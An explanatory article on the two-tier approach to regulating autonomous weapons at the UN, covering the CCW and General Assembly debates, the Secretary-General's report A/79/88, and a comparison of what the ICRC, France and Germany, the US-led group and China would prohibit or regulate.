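# The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons in UN General Assembly debates

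## What the two-tier approach is and how it came before the General Assembly

The two-tier approach is a proposal for international rules under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the development and use of all the others. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, and also in the General Assembly in New York since 2022. Most of them now accept two tiers as a workable structure, but they disagree about what should go into each tier and whether the rules should be legally binding.

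### The weapons and the law

Many governments share the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and proposes rules to states. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings of the surroundings match a target profile, a generalized pattern of sensor data that represents a kind of target. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, when, or where.

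Such weapons already exist. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a designated area for enemy radar and dives on it, without its operator needing to know the radar's location beforehand. Another is the Phalanx, an American naval gun that automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. States have no agreed definition, as they noted in their replies for the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, A/79/88), and some would exclude missile defences.

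International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any other. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions to spare civilians, including calling off a strike if the target turns out to be the wrong one. These rules require judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment, which is difficult when the weapon's user does not know exactly what it will strike or when.

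Governments disagree about whether such value judgements can be delegated to machines. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a review of the 2021 talks written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun reports that Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that they cannot. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that the law does not expressly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might even improve compliance.

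The two tiers build on an older distinction in the same body of law, between weapons that are unlawful by nature and weapons that are lawful but can be used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful by nature if it is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, and even careful use of it is unlawful. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but firing it at civilians is a crime. A ban suits the first kind of weapon, and limits on where, when and against what a force may use a weapon suit the second.

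Autonomous weapons do not divide neatly along this line. In a later essay for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bruun points out that they have no characteristic effect that the law already condemns, and that they are not necessarily an unlawful class in the way chemical or biological weapons are. A radar-hunting drone raises quite different legal questions over open sea than over a city. So somebody has to decide which autonomous weapons belong in the prohibited tier, and they cannot simply derive the answer from existing law.

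Past treaties show that states can make such decisions without first defining a class of weapon. Bruun finds a mix of bans and restrictions in the conventions on chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, among others, and sorts the bans by whether they refer to a weapon's physical make-up, function, effects or use. One protocol, for instance, bans attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons within a concentration of civilians, whatever the weapon's design. This precedent is relevant because India argues that states must define autonomous weapons before they can regulate them, while Pakistan and Palestine argue that they need not. Less encouragingly, Bruun also observes that where states have had to decide by consensus, the outright bans have mostly been on weapons in which no army had shown much interest, such as lasers that blind permanently.

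### Two forums

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) says the parties took up the subject in 2013 at the suggestion of Brazil and France. Informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. These affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people, not machines, remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles left open whether states should write a treaty, a political declaration or nothing new.

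The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a decision. Creutz (2026) writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this allows individual great powers to block progress.

In the General Assembly, all 193 UN members have a vote and a majority carries a resolution. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. No single state can block them, but the resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. The Assembly can also commission reports, convene talks and, if enough states wish, open negotiations on a treaty, which would bind only the states that join.

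States therefore argue about the forum almost as much as about the weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) summarizes the committee's November 2023 debate, in which Russia called the expert group the only ideal forum for the subject. Russia argued that the group includes the states most active in the relevant research and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The United States voted for that year's draft resolution but opposed any parallel process that would weaken the group.

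Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, takes the other side. Minor writes for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. He notes that the CCW has only 128 parties, that many Caribbean and Pacific states are outside it or have no diplomats in Geneva, and that a minority has used the consensus rule to prevent any substantive result. The record of the talks supports the complaint about consensus. Russia's point about which states take part also has some force, and Minor concedes that an effective treaty would need the partnership of states with military interests in these weapons.

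### From one ban to two tiers

The first public proposals had a single tier. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School called for a treaty to ban "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that choose targets and use force with no human input or only limited supervision. The proposal offered little guidance on weapons with some autonomy that armies already used and did not intend to give up.

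The two-part structure took hold in 2021, when the expert group's mandate was running out and a CCW review conference was due in December. On 12 May the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules. These would ban both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration, area and circumstances of use and by requiring human supervision. Article 36 welcomed both the structure and the call for new law in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published the following week. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that had begun by demanding a ban, responded to a request from the group's chair that spring with *Recommendations on the Normative and Operational Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which combines prohibitions with positive obligations.

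France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) proposed a similar structure. States would commit not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate entirely outside a human chain of command. They could have other lethal weapons with autonomous features if they kept human control and responsibility, reviewed the weapons' legality and took steps to reduce the risks. France also distinguished "fully" autonomous lethal weapons from others in its own *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021). Neither paper proposed a treaty.

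The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, soon took the Franco-German idea as a model, Bruun reports, and suggested prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could write workable rules based on degrees of autonomy. Opinion in the group moved towards regulating weapons by how forces use them, and prohibiting those that no force could use in compliance with humanitarian law. The chair's draft report still had two parts, and Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) describes its structure as "two track". Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft, and the chair could only issue it as a personal summary that year.

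Among the participants of 2021, the ICRC has the best claim to having proposed the two-tier structure first, because its position has the earliest firm date. The UN issued the Franco-German paper on 27 September, but the proposal must have circulated earlier, since the chair's revised text of 20 September already drew on it. Older weapons treaties had already combined bans and restrictions for decades.

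The name is harder to trace, and who coined it remains unsettled. It appears in neither the ICRC position nor the Franco-German outline. In their *Working paper* (2022), which the UN issued on 9 August 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden urged the expert group to "seek consensus on a two-tier approach". But Bruun, looking back on 2021, already wrote of growing support for a "so-called two-tier approach", and cited a Finnish commentary of June 2021 and a Swiss statement of that September on the problem of what each tier should contain. Diplomats in Geneva were probably using the expression a year before the working paper.

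### Rival papers in 2022 and an agreed text in 2023

The seven European governments argued that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are already "de facto prohibited", and that states should recognize this and act on it at national level. On this reading, the first tier, which covers prohibited weapons, restates existing law and adds no new ban. Their paper refers to commitments by states but leaves their legal form open.

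Eleven other states wanted a treaty and submitted a draft Protocol VI to the CCW, which already has five protocols. The sponsors were seven Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay) and Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. A protocol would bind every state that accepted it, so the draft directly raised the question of legal form in the group. The draft and the European paper both came late in the year, so the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had to add them in a second edition of its comparison, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

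Boulanin's review of the 2022 talks for SIPRI, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, sorts the year's ten written proposals by their premise. The British, Russian and American-led papers assume that humanitarian law is sufficient and propose voluntary measures to help states comply with it. The others assume that new limits are necessary, though only some propose a binding instrument. Boulanin nevertheless found that most states could agree that the two-tier approach was one possible way to proceed. He reports that even the governments behind the British and American-led papers acknowledged that their proposals were not necessarily incompatible with it. The head of the American delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function", meaning that the group should settle the content of the rules before deciding whether to make them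 legally binding.

Little of this made it into the final report, which recommended only that discussion of the proposals should "intensify" in 2023. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India had spent much of the July 2022 session on procedure and objected to most of the chair's text. That October, seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. The statement committed them to nothing, but it brought the subject to New York, where the states that had objected in Geneva had no veto.

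The expert group made more progress in 2023, when it adopted by consensus a report that outlines both tiers in paragraphs 21 and 22. Under these paragraphs, states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. For other systems they should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations, and they should train the operators. Supporters of two tiers could now point to language that Russia and the United States had both accepted. However, the prohibition restates a duty that no government disputed, and neither paragraph bans a weapon that existing law would allow.

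### The joint call and resolution 78/241

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to conclude a new treaty by the end of 2026. Perrin summarizes their proposal as specific prohibitions, for example on the autonomous targeting of people, and restrictions on where, when and for how long forces use other autonomous weapons, against what targets and under what supervision. This is close to the ICRC's 2021 position, with the addition of the Secretary-General's support and a deadline. Guterres and Spoljaric accepted that general rules of international law already apply, but feared that without specific rules each state would interpret the general ones differently. Russia took the opposite view in the First Committee a few weeks later, saying that the law applies in full and needs no adaptation to these weapons.

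On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies as its first on the subject, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), does not mention two tiers or call for any prohibitions or regulations; the word "prohibitions" occurs only in the full title of the CCW. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble noting the progress in Geneva and "the various proposals presented". It also stresses the urgency of addressing the matter "in particular through" the expert group, wording that a government attached to the Geneva forum could accept. The term first appeared in an Assembly resolution a year later, when the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), resolution 79/62, described the Secretary-General's calls for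 a treaty as "in line with a two-tier approach".

In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also asked him to submit a substantive report reflecting the full range of these views, with the replies in an annex, and to invite contributions from the ICRC, regional organizations, campaigners, scientists and industry. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs wrote to governments on 1 February 2024, and A/79/88 contains the replies it received by 25 May.

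## What the Secretary-General's report A/79/88 says

UN General Assembly document A/79/88 is 179 pages long, but the report itself takes up only about 15. Most of the rest consists of replies, with those from governments and the European Union in annex I and those from the ICRC and civil society in annex II. The Assembly had also invited industry to contribute, but annex II has no heading for it. The document is dated 1 July 2024. Guterres released an advance copy on 6 August, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General’s report*.

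Sections II to VI summarize what states wrote, "without prejudice to their individual positions", so the summary's wording does not commit any government. These sections leave out the views of the ICRC and the campaigners, and they do not say which states hold each view. Guterres gives his own conclusions in section VII. UN members did not negotiate or adopt the summary or the conclusions.

### Support for two tiers

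The summary mentions the two-tier approach by name in two places. Paragraph 54 lists convergence on the approach among what states saw as the expert group's most notable achievements, alongside the 11 guiding principles of 2019. A footnote cites the two paragraphs of the group's 2023 report that outline the tiers.

According to paragraph 68, "many States" support a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law and appropriately regulate all others. This definition separates the two tiers only by whether a weapon can be used lawfully. It does not mention human control or the targeting of people, and it leaves open whether the rules should be legally binding.

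A government can therefore support two tiers in this sense without accepting any new ban. In paragraph 23, several states repeat the European argument of 2022 that existing law already prohibits weapons of this kind. Paragraph 68 is slightly wider than the Geneva text of 2023 because it refers to international law as a whole. This could matter because, as some replies pointed out, human rights law is stricter than humanitarian law about the use of force. But nothing in the summary indicates that the supporters of two tiers had this difference in mind.

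The summary covers the need for new law separately. Paragraph 67 reports that several states want to strengthen the legal framework, while others consider it sufficient for new military capabilities, including autonomous weapons. Several states called for negotiations on a treaty to clarify how humanitarian law applies and to fill gaps in it. Several others said that existing humanitarian law is enough and that no treaty is necessary (paragraph 72). States between these positions wanted a shared understanding of existing law first, wanted to know what a treaty would add, or would accept either a political or a legal instrument. One suggestion was a moratorium on developing these weapons until states adopt an instrument.

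### What the replies would prohibit

According to paragraph 75, many states called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and on those that cannot operate in accordance with humanitarian law. The first class goes beyond the definition in paragraph 68, though how far depends on what "completely" means. A weapon whose human supervisor only watches a screen is arguably not completely outside human control. Elsewhere in the summary, several states insisted that such nominal input is not sufficient.

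Paragraph 76 then lists the features that, in the view of one state or another, make compliance with humanitarian law impossible. A weapon would be unlawful if it

- is inherently indiscriminate;
- cannot distinguish combatants from civilians;
- is designed to apply force against civilians or civilian objects;
- cannot determine whether an attack would cause excessive incidental damage to civilian objects;
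- causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- has effects that its users cannot reliably predict, understand or explain; or
- has effects that its users cannot limit and control.

Some of these features restate the old rules on weapons that are unlawful by nature, but others are more demanding. The radar-hunting Harpy cannot judge whether the damage around a radar station would be excessive, so the people who launch it have to do that beforehand. If the fourth feature is a test of the machine alone, it would put the Harpy and probably most existing autonomous weapons in the prohibited tier. It would prohibit far fewer if it tests the machine together with its users. The summary leaves unclear which is meant and how many states support each item.

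After this list, paragraph 77 says in a single sentence that "several States" called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target humans directly. The summary includes this ban neither in its definition of the two tiers nor among the features that make a weapon unlawful, so it treats the ban as an additional proposal. "Several" is also a weaker quantifier than the summary uses for the bans in paragraph 75. The ICRC had made the ban on targeting people one of the two bans in its own version of the approach in 2021.

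### What they would regulate

Several states wanted rules for every autonomous weapon that the prohibitions did not cover. According to paragraph 80, these rules are meant to keep humans in control, particularly of the critical functions, preserve a chain of human command and responsibility, and ensure compliance with the law throughout a system's life. Some respondents noted that autonomy is a matter of degree, so states might need a range of measures for different weapons.

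Most of the measures in paragraphs 81 and 82 would limit how forces use a weapon. States could restrict the duration, area and scale of its use and the number of engagements. They could also confine it to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacks on bridges, houses and other objects that become military objectives only through their location or use. Other measures concern preparation: legal reviews, rigorous testing, training for operators and decision makers, and a register of the weapons.

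A proposal to require human approval of "any decision to use force" does not fit easily in the regulated tier. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that needs approval before each strike is not autonomous, so this requirement would amount to a general ban unless "decision" means the decision to activate the weapon. The summary lists the proposal with legal reviews, which practically no government opposes.

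### How many states

The report does not define "many" or "several" or give figures for them. Figures are hard to work out from Annex I because some states replied alone, some in groups, and some both ways. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) gives a figure of 73 states. Annex I lists only 43 individual replies, so the higher figure presumably includes states that replied only through a group.

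The most detailed count is *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the research and monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. It summarizes the position in each submission and counts 58 replies from states, groups of states and international organizations, including 49 from individual states. Thirty-five replies clearly supported negotiations on a binding instrument, and 47 supported some form of prohibitions or regulations. At least 12 therefore favoured some limits without clearly supporting treaty negotiations.

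Four of its figures can be set beside the wording of the UN summary:

| Position | Wording in A/79/88 | Submissions out of 58, by Automated Decision Research |
|---|---|---|
| Human control matters | "many States" | 36 |
| The CCW, or its expert group, is an appropriate forum | "many States" | 27 |
| States should negotiate a binding instrument | "several States" | 35 |
| States should ban autonomous weapons that target people | "several States" | 12 |

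The tally includes some replies that arrived late, and its categories differ a little from the report's, so the two do not match exactly. Even so, the report uses "several" for positions counted in 12 and in 35 submissions, and "many" for one counted in 27. The weaker quantifier in paragraph 77 would therefore prove little by itself. The tally is better evidence that the ban on targeting people had much less support than a treaty did.

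Automated Decision Research warns that the short summaries in its tally cannot reflect every nuance and may contain translation errors. The tally also counts some governments more than once. Costa Rica, for example, replied individually and also stands behind the submissions of the Ibero-American summit, a Latin American and Caribbean conference and the sponsors of draft Protocol VI. This double counting does not much change the proportion in favour of a treaty, because the country summaries show about 30 of the 49 individual states supporting one. But Klare and Liang are wrong to treat submissions as states when they report that "47 states" supported prohibitions or regulations. That category is also so broad that it could include both a government content to restate existing law and one that wants sweeping new bans.

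Stop Killer Robots also has a stake in the result. The essay *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* sets out the campaign's demand for a treaty banning weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Its *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) urged states to obtain a negotiating mandate through the General Assembly. A high count in favour of a treaty helps the campaign's case. But it also published a low figure for its proposed ban on targeting people and a fairly high one for the Geneva forum, which it wanted states to look beyond. Anyone can also check the summaries against the original replies. The figures are reasonable approximations.

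Blanchard and Goussac found in a 2025 study for SIPRI that states weigh more factors than they express in the multilateral debate, which can falsely appear to offer only a choice about whether to negotiate a treaty. A count of governments for and against a treaty therefore leaves out some of what they consider.

### What Guterres asked for

Section VII is more emphatic than the summary before it. Guterres finds "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, although the summary records the view that a focus on meaningful human control is not useful. In paragraph 89, he calls machines with the power and discretion to take human lives politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and says international law should ban them.

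In paragraph 90, the Secretary-General proposes a binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or oversight and that cannot be used" lawfully under humanitarian law, and regulate all other types. This is a two-tier structure, though he does not use the term.

The "and" between the two conditions makes the scope of the ban unclear. If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban covers only weapons that are already unlawful, and not even all of those. A weapon that operated without any human control but could comply with the law would only be regulated. If either condition is enough, the treaty would ban that weapon too, and so go beyond existing law. Guterres may instead have meant that the second condition follows from the first, on the view that a weapon without human control can never comply.

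Guterres's earlier wording does not resolve this. He first set the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief. There the phrase has a comma and reads "and which cannot be used", which slightly favours reading it as a consequence. But paragraph 75 of the 2024 report clearly describes two classes of weapon. The narrow reading is the hardest to reconcile with paragraph 89, where Guterres calls for urgent action to preserve human control, though a government that wants a prohibited tier with nothing new in it could still adopt that reading.

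In the last sentence of paragraph 90, Guterres calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". The treaty proposal that precedes this sentence does not include such targeting among its prohibitions. A supporter of the ban can reasonably infer that Guterres wants the treaty to include it, especially after his remarks on machines that take lives. A government that opposes the ban can reply that he condemned the practice but did not list it.

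Almost the same sentence appears in the October 2023 appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. That text describes the prohibited tier differently, as autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be predicted, such as those controlled by machine learning. Perrin counts the targeting of people among the appeal's prohibitions, which is a natural reading of the "moral line", but the appeal does not state a separate ban on it. Within a year, Guterres had put his name to two different descriptions of what a treaty should prohibit.

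### From the report to the consultations

Guterres asked the parties to the CCW to complete the expert group's mandate as soon as possible and encouraged the General Assembly to continue its own work. In paragraph 92, he suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters in the report.

The Assembly took up this suggestion on 2 December 2024 in resolution 79/62, which it adopted by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. It noted the report "with appreciation" and convened two days of open consultations in New York in 2025 to consider it. The consultations were to cover the full range of views, including proposals that the expert group had not examined in detail, while still supporting the group's work. The Assembly also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but did not open negotiations, which Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes to strong opposition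 from the United States and a few other governments.

In May 2025, the United Nations published a video message to the consultations in which Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline. When he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal through the ICRC in August 2026, they asked for negotiations to "begin now". The CCW review conference that November did not open negotiations, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), and the deadline will pass without a treaty.

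## Which weapons each version would prohibit

The replies annexed to UN General Assembly document A/79/88 are much more specific about what the prohibited tier should include than the document's summary is. The four most notable versions come from the ICRC, from France and Germany, from a group led by the United States, and from China. None would ban missile defences, and they differ most over weapons that search for people.

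### The ICRC

In its March 2024 submission, the ICRC proposes two bans, both of which would cover developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons. One would prohibit unpredictable weapons. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it to apply force. They must also be able to predict its effects and limit them as humanitarian law requires. A weapon that fails either requirement would be illegal. The ban also covers weapons "used in such a manner" that users cannot meet these requirements, so the same weapon could be legal in open desert but illegal in a town.

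The other ban is on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. These are weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or that have a target profile representing people in some other way. Bruun quotes very similar wording from existing rules on mines. The ban depends on what the weapon searches for, so a weapon that searches for tanks would not be covered, even though its strikes would usually kill the crews.

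The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons within limits. Forces could direct them only at targets that are military objectives by nature. They would have to limit the number of engagements and restrict where, when and in what situations they used the weapons, partly to avoid concentrations of civilians. As far as feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. A weapon that did not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself once it no longer served its military purpose.

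The treaty would not have to mention "human control". In the ICRC's view, humanitarian law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. Leaving the phrase out should make the proposal easier to discuss with governments that dislike it.

Kiribati copies the ICRC's wording for both bans into its reply. For legal and ethical reasons, Malawi wants to prohibit weapons that target people. Palestine would prohibit weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and weapons that forces cannot use under meaningful human control. It would also disregard what it calls a "nominal human input", and so would the ICRC. If any human input after activation took a weapon out of the definition, a manufacturer could avoid both tiers by adding a button that the operator presses without thinking.

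Other governments propose similar but not identical bans. Austria would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people in a way that violates human dignity and the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. This ban is as wide as the ICRC's if Austria believes that all autonomous targeting of people violates these standards, but the wording leaves room for exceptions. New Zealand seeks to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for example because users cannot predict or control them and they fail ethical requirements. Its summary of its position does not mention a ban on targeting people.

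The Philippines would prohibit weapons designed for use outside meaningful human control, much like draft Protocol VI, which it co-sponsors. Its list of prohibitions has no separate entry for weapons that target people, although it insists that human targets must never become "mere data for machines and algorithms to interpret". Whether a drone that searches for people could ever be under meaningful human control is open to interpretation.

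Pakistan's proposal may rule out weapons that target people, as the ICRC's would, even though it leaves them out of its prohibited tier. Its rules for the regulated tier would restrict targets to "only objects that are military objectives by nature". People are not objects, so a literal reading of this rule would exclude them as targets.

### France and Germany

France and Germany would prohibit weapons that operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command. France's reply adds three classes based on existing law: weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate or control.

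The two governments defined "outside human control" more precisely in a 2024 working paper with Bulgaria, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. According to Norway, the phrase refers to weapons that can set their own objectives, or that can change their programme or mission framework without human validation. A weapon that only picks its own targets is therefore not outside human control, provided a commander has set its task. France calls such a weapon "partially" autonomous. Commanders could let it identify, select and engage targets within a framework limited in time, space and objectives, and a person would have to approve any substantial change.

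This leaves a small prohibited class, since few commanders would want a weapon that chose its own mission. The ban would also add little to existing law. Germany describes the weapons it would prohibit as "ipso facto prohibited", and Norway wants to spell the ban out only for clarity. The proposed legal form has changed since the Franco-German paper of 2021. Both governments now support an additional protocol to the CCW, although Germany asks for a binding text only for the prohibitions and does not specify the form of the regulations.

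Germany also uses the vocabulary differently from the ICRC, reserving "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for the weapons it would prohibit. It calls Patriot, the American air and missile defence system, "automatic" because fixed rules determine how it detects and engages targets, whereas an autonomous system calculates probabilities. This distinction keeps missile defences out of the prohibited tier, but it is a poor guide to risk. A gun that fired at any warm, human-sized object would also follow a fixed rule, so it would count as automatic under Germany's test. Singapore points out in its reply that autonomous weapons can run on rules-based programming and need not use artificial intelligence.

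### The US-led draft articles

The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom have submitted draft articles to the expert group. According to the American reply, the articles contain measures against autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. On this view, autonomy itself does not make a weapon unlawful.

The legality of every other weapon depends on how it is used. An attack must satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Combatants may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions to identify, select or engage a target, but they must do so in good faith, with due diligence and in light of the information available at the time. The articles also list measures for the development stage and for accountability.

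The United States does not use "meaningful human control" in its own policies and thinks that a focus on control obscures the real issue of whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It holds that people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", with no fixed level for all situations. It expects autonomous functions to become preferable to manual control in more situations as engineers improve the technology. South Korea adds that compliance with the law does not necessarily require human involvement. The United Kingdom, another sponsor, is closer to the French position and opposes weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate levels of human involvement and accountability".

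In practice, the American-led ban is probably not much narrower than the French one. Three of France's four classes restate law that the draft articles also apply. The fourth, weapons outside human control, widens the ban only if such a weapon could be used lawfully, and France's allies in the 2024 paper doubt that it could.

### China

In its 2024 reply, China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should consider prohibiting by a legal instrument, and "acceptable" ones, which need measures to reduce risk. The reply refers to five characteristics of unacceptable weapons but does not list them. They appear in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

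- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and means;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

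A weapon apparently must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban. The working paper proposes a legal instrument, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako also reads the list as cumulative, and finds that China kept to it through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

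On this reading, China's proposed ban is narrower than existing law. A weapon that killed regardless of conditions and targets would be inherently indiscriminate, and therefore already unlawful, whether or not it could learn. Adding an off switch would take it out of China's prohibited class, but it would still be indiscriminate.

Lawfare pointed out this narrowness in 2018, when China put forward the same five characteristics. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) recounts that in April of that year the Chinese delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but, according to campaigners, stressed that it meant a ban on use only. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The later papers refer to prohibiting the weapons but do not specify whether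 this includes developing them.

Some weapons would escape China's ban but still fail its conditions for acceptable weapons. Acceptable weapons must comply with humanitarian law and always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A weapon that nobody could recall, but that did not learn or kill indiscriminately, would fit neither category. Mako assumes that China would allow any weapon that lacked even one of the five characteristics if there were "appropriate" human involvement. The text can also be read more strictly, as requiring states to make the weapon recallable first, but China leaves the specific measures to each country.

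### Four weapons under the four versions

The table applies each version to four weapons, assuming a commander has activated them for a particular mission. Entries marked "stated" come directly from texts by each version's supporters, and the others are inferences.

| Weapon | ICRC | France and Germany | US-led draft articles | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot-type missile defence in automatic mode | Regulated, because it selects targets itself but looks for objects | Allowed as "automatic" (stated by Germany) | Allowed, subject to the law on its use (stated by the United States) | Acceptable if operators can suspend it |
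| Loitering munition that searches for a military vehicle profile | Regulated, with limits on area, time and number of strikes | Regulated as "partially" autonomous | Allowed, with legality depending on the attack | Acceptable if people can suspend it at any time; otherwise in neither category |
| Drone that searches for people | Prohibited (stated) | Regulated, unless it cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law | Allowed, unless no lawful use is possible | Prohibited only with all five characteristics |
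| System that changes its own objectives | Prohibited if users cannot predict its functioning or limit its effects, which is likely | Prohibited if no person validates the change (stated) | Prohibited only if no lawful use is possible | Not prohibited for this alone |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Whether it would be prohibited depends heavily on its target profile, the type of object it is set to attack. The ICRC would limit targets to military objectives by nature, which would allow a munition that searched for tanks but not one that searched for pickup trucks, even if fighters often drove them. The American-led group would let the commander judge whether a truck was a lawful target.

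A software change could also move a drone from one row of the table to another. Article 36 (2024), which supports the ban on targeting people, urges states to think of autonomous weapons as systems or processes instead of physical objects like landmines. The same aircraft could be legal with a target profile for tanks but illegal with one for people. That would make the ICRC's ban hard to verify by inspecting weapons, although states could still judge how a force had used them.

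### The dispute over targeting people

The ICRC's legal case against anti-personnel autonomous weapons starts from the difficulty of writing a target profile for people. A tank normally remains a military objective, but soldiers are lawful targets only until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The signs that a person's status has changed depend on context, and nobody can list them all in advance, so a generalized profile is likely to miss some. The ICRC argued again in March 2026 that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. New Zealand raises the same difficulty in its reply, although it does not propose banning these weapons there.

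The American reply does not discuss banning autonomous weapons from targeting people, but its general argument counts against such a ban. The United States contends that weapons which select and engage targets can be more precise than weapons that do not, and can put civilians at less risk. If so, using them serves one of the main purposes of humanitarian law. The summary in A/79/88 also reports the view that autonomous weapons could avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. An exhausted or frightened soldier may fail to notice that someone is surrendering. If machines made fewer such mistakes, the ban could lead to more deaths.

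The evidence for this is weaker for people than for objects. The United States cites decades of experience with Patriot, the naval weapon system Aegis, and homing weapons that find their target after launch. Intercepting a missile does not show that a sensor can recognize a wounded soldier or a raised pair of hands. Sweden and Switzerland also mention possible benefits for civilians, but Switzerland limits them to specific applications and certain conditions. The Philippines accepts that artificial intelligence can improve precision and does not oppose its use in navigation and precision guidance, but insists on human control over the use of force.

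The argument that legality depends on use is harder to answer. An artillery shell cannot recognize surrender either, but the law does not ban artillery; it requires the people who fire to judge what they are likely to hit. If a commander has good reason to believe that only enemy fighters will be in a trench for the next five minutes, a drone that attacks anyone there during that time could be as lawful as a shell. But the drone selects a person after the commander has made that judgement, and the longer it searches, the more likely the judgement is to be out of date. This risk supports strict limits on time and place more clearly than a ban in all circumstances.

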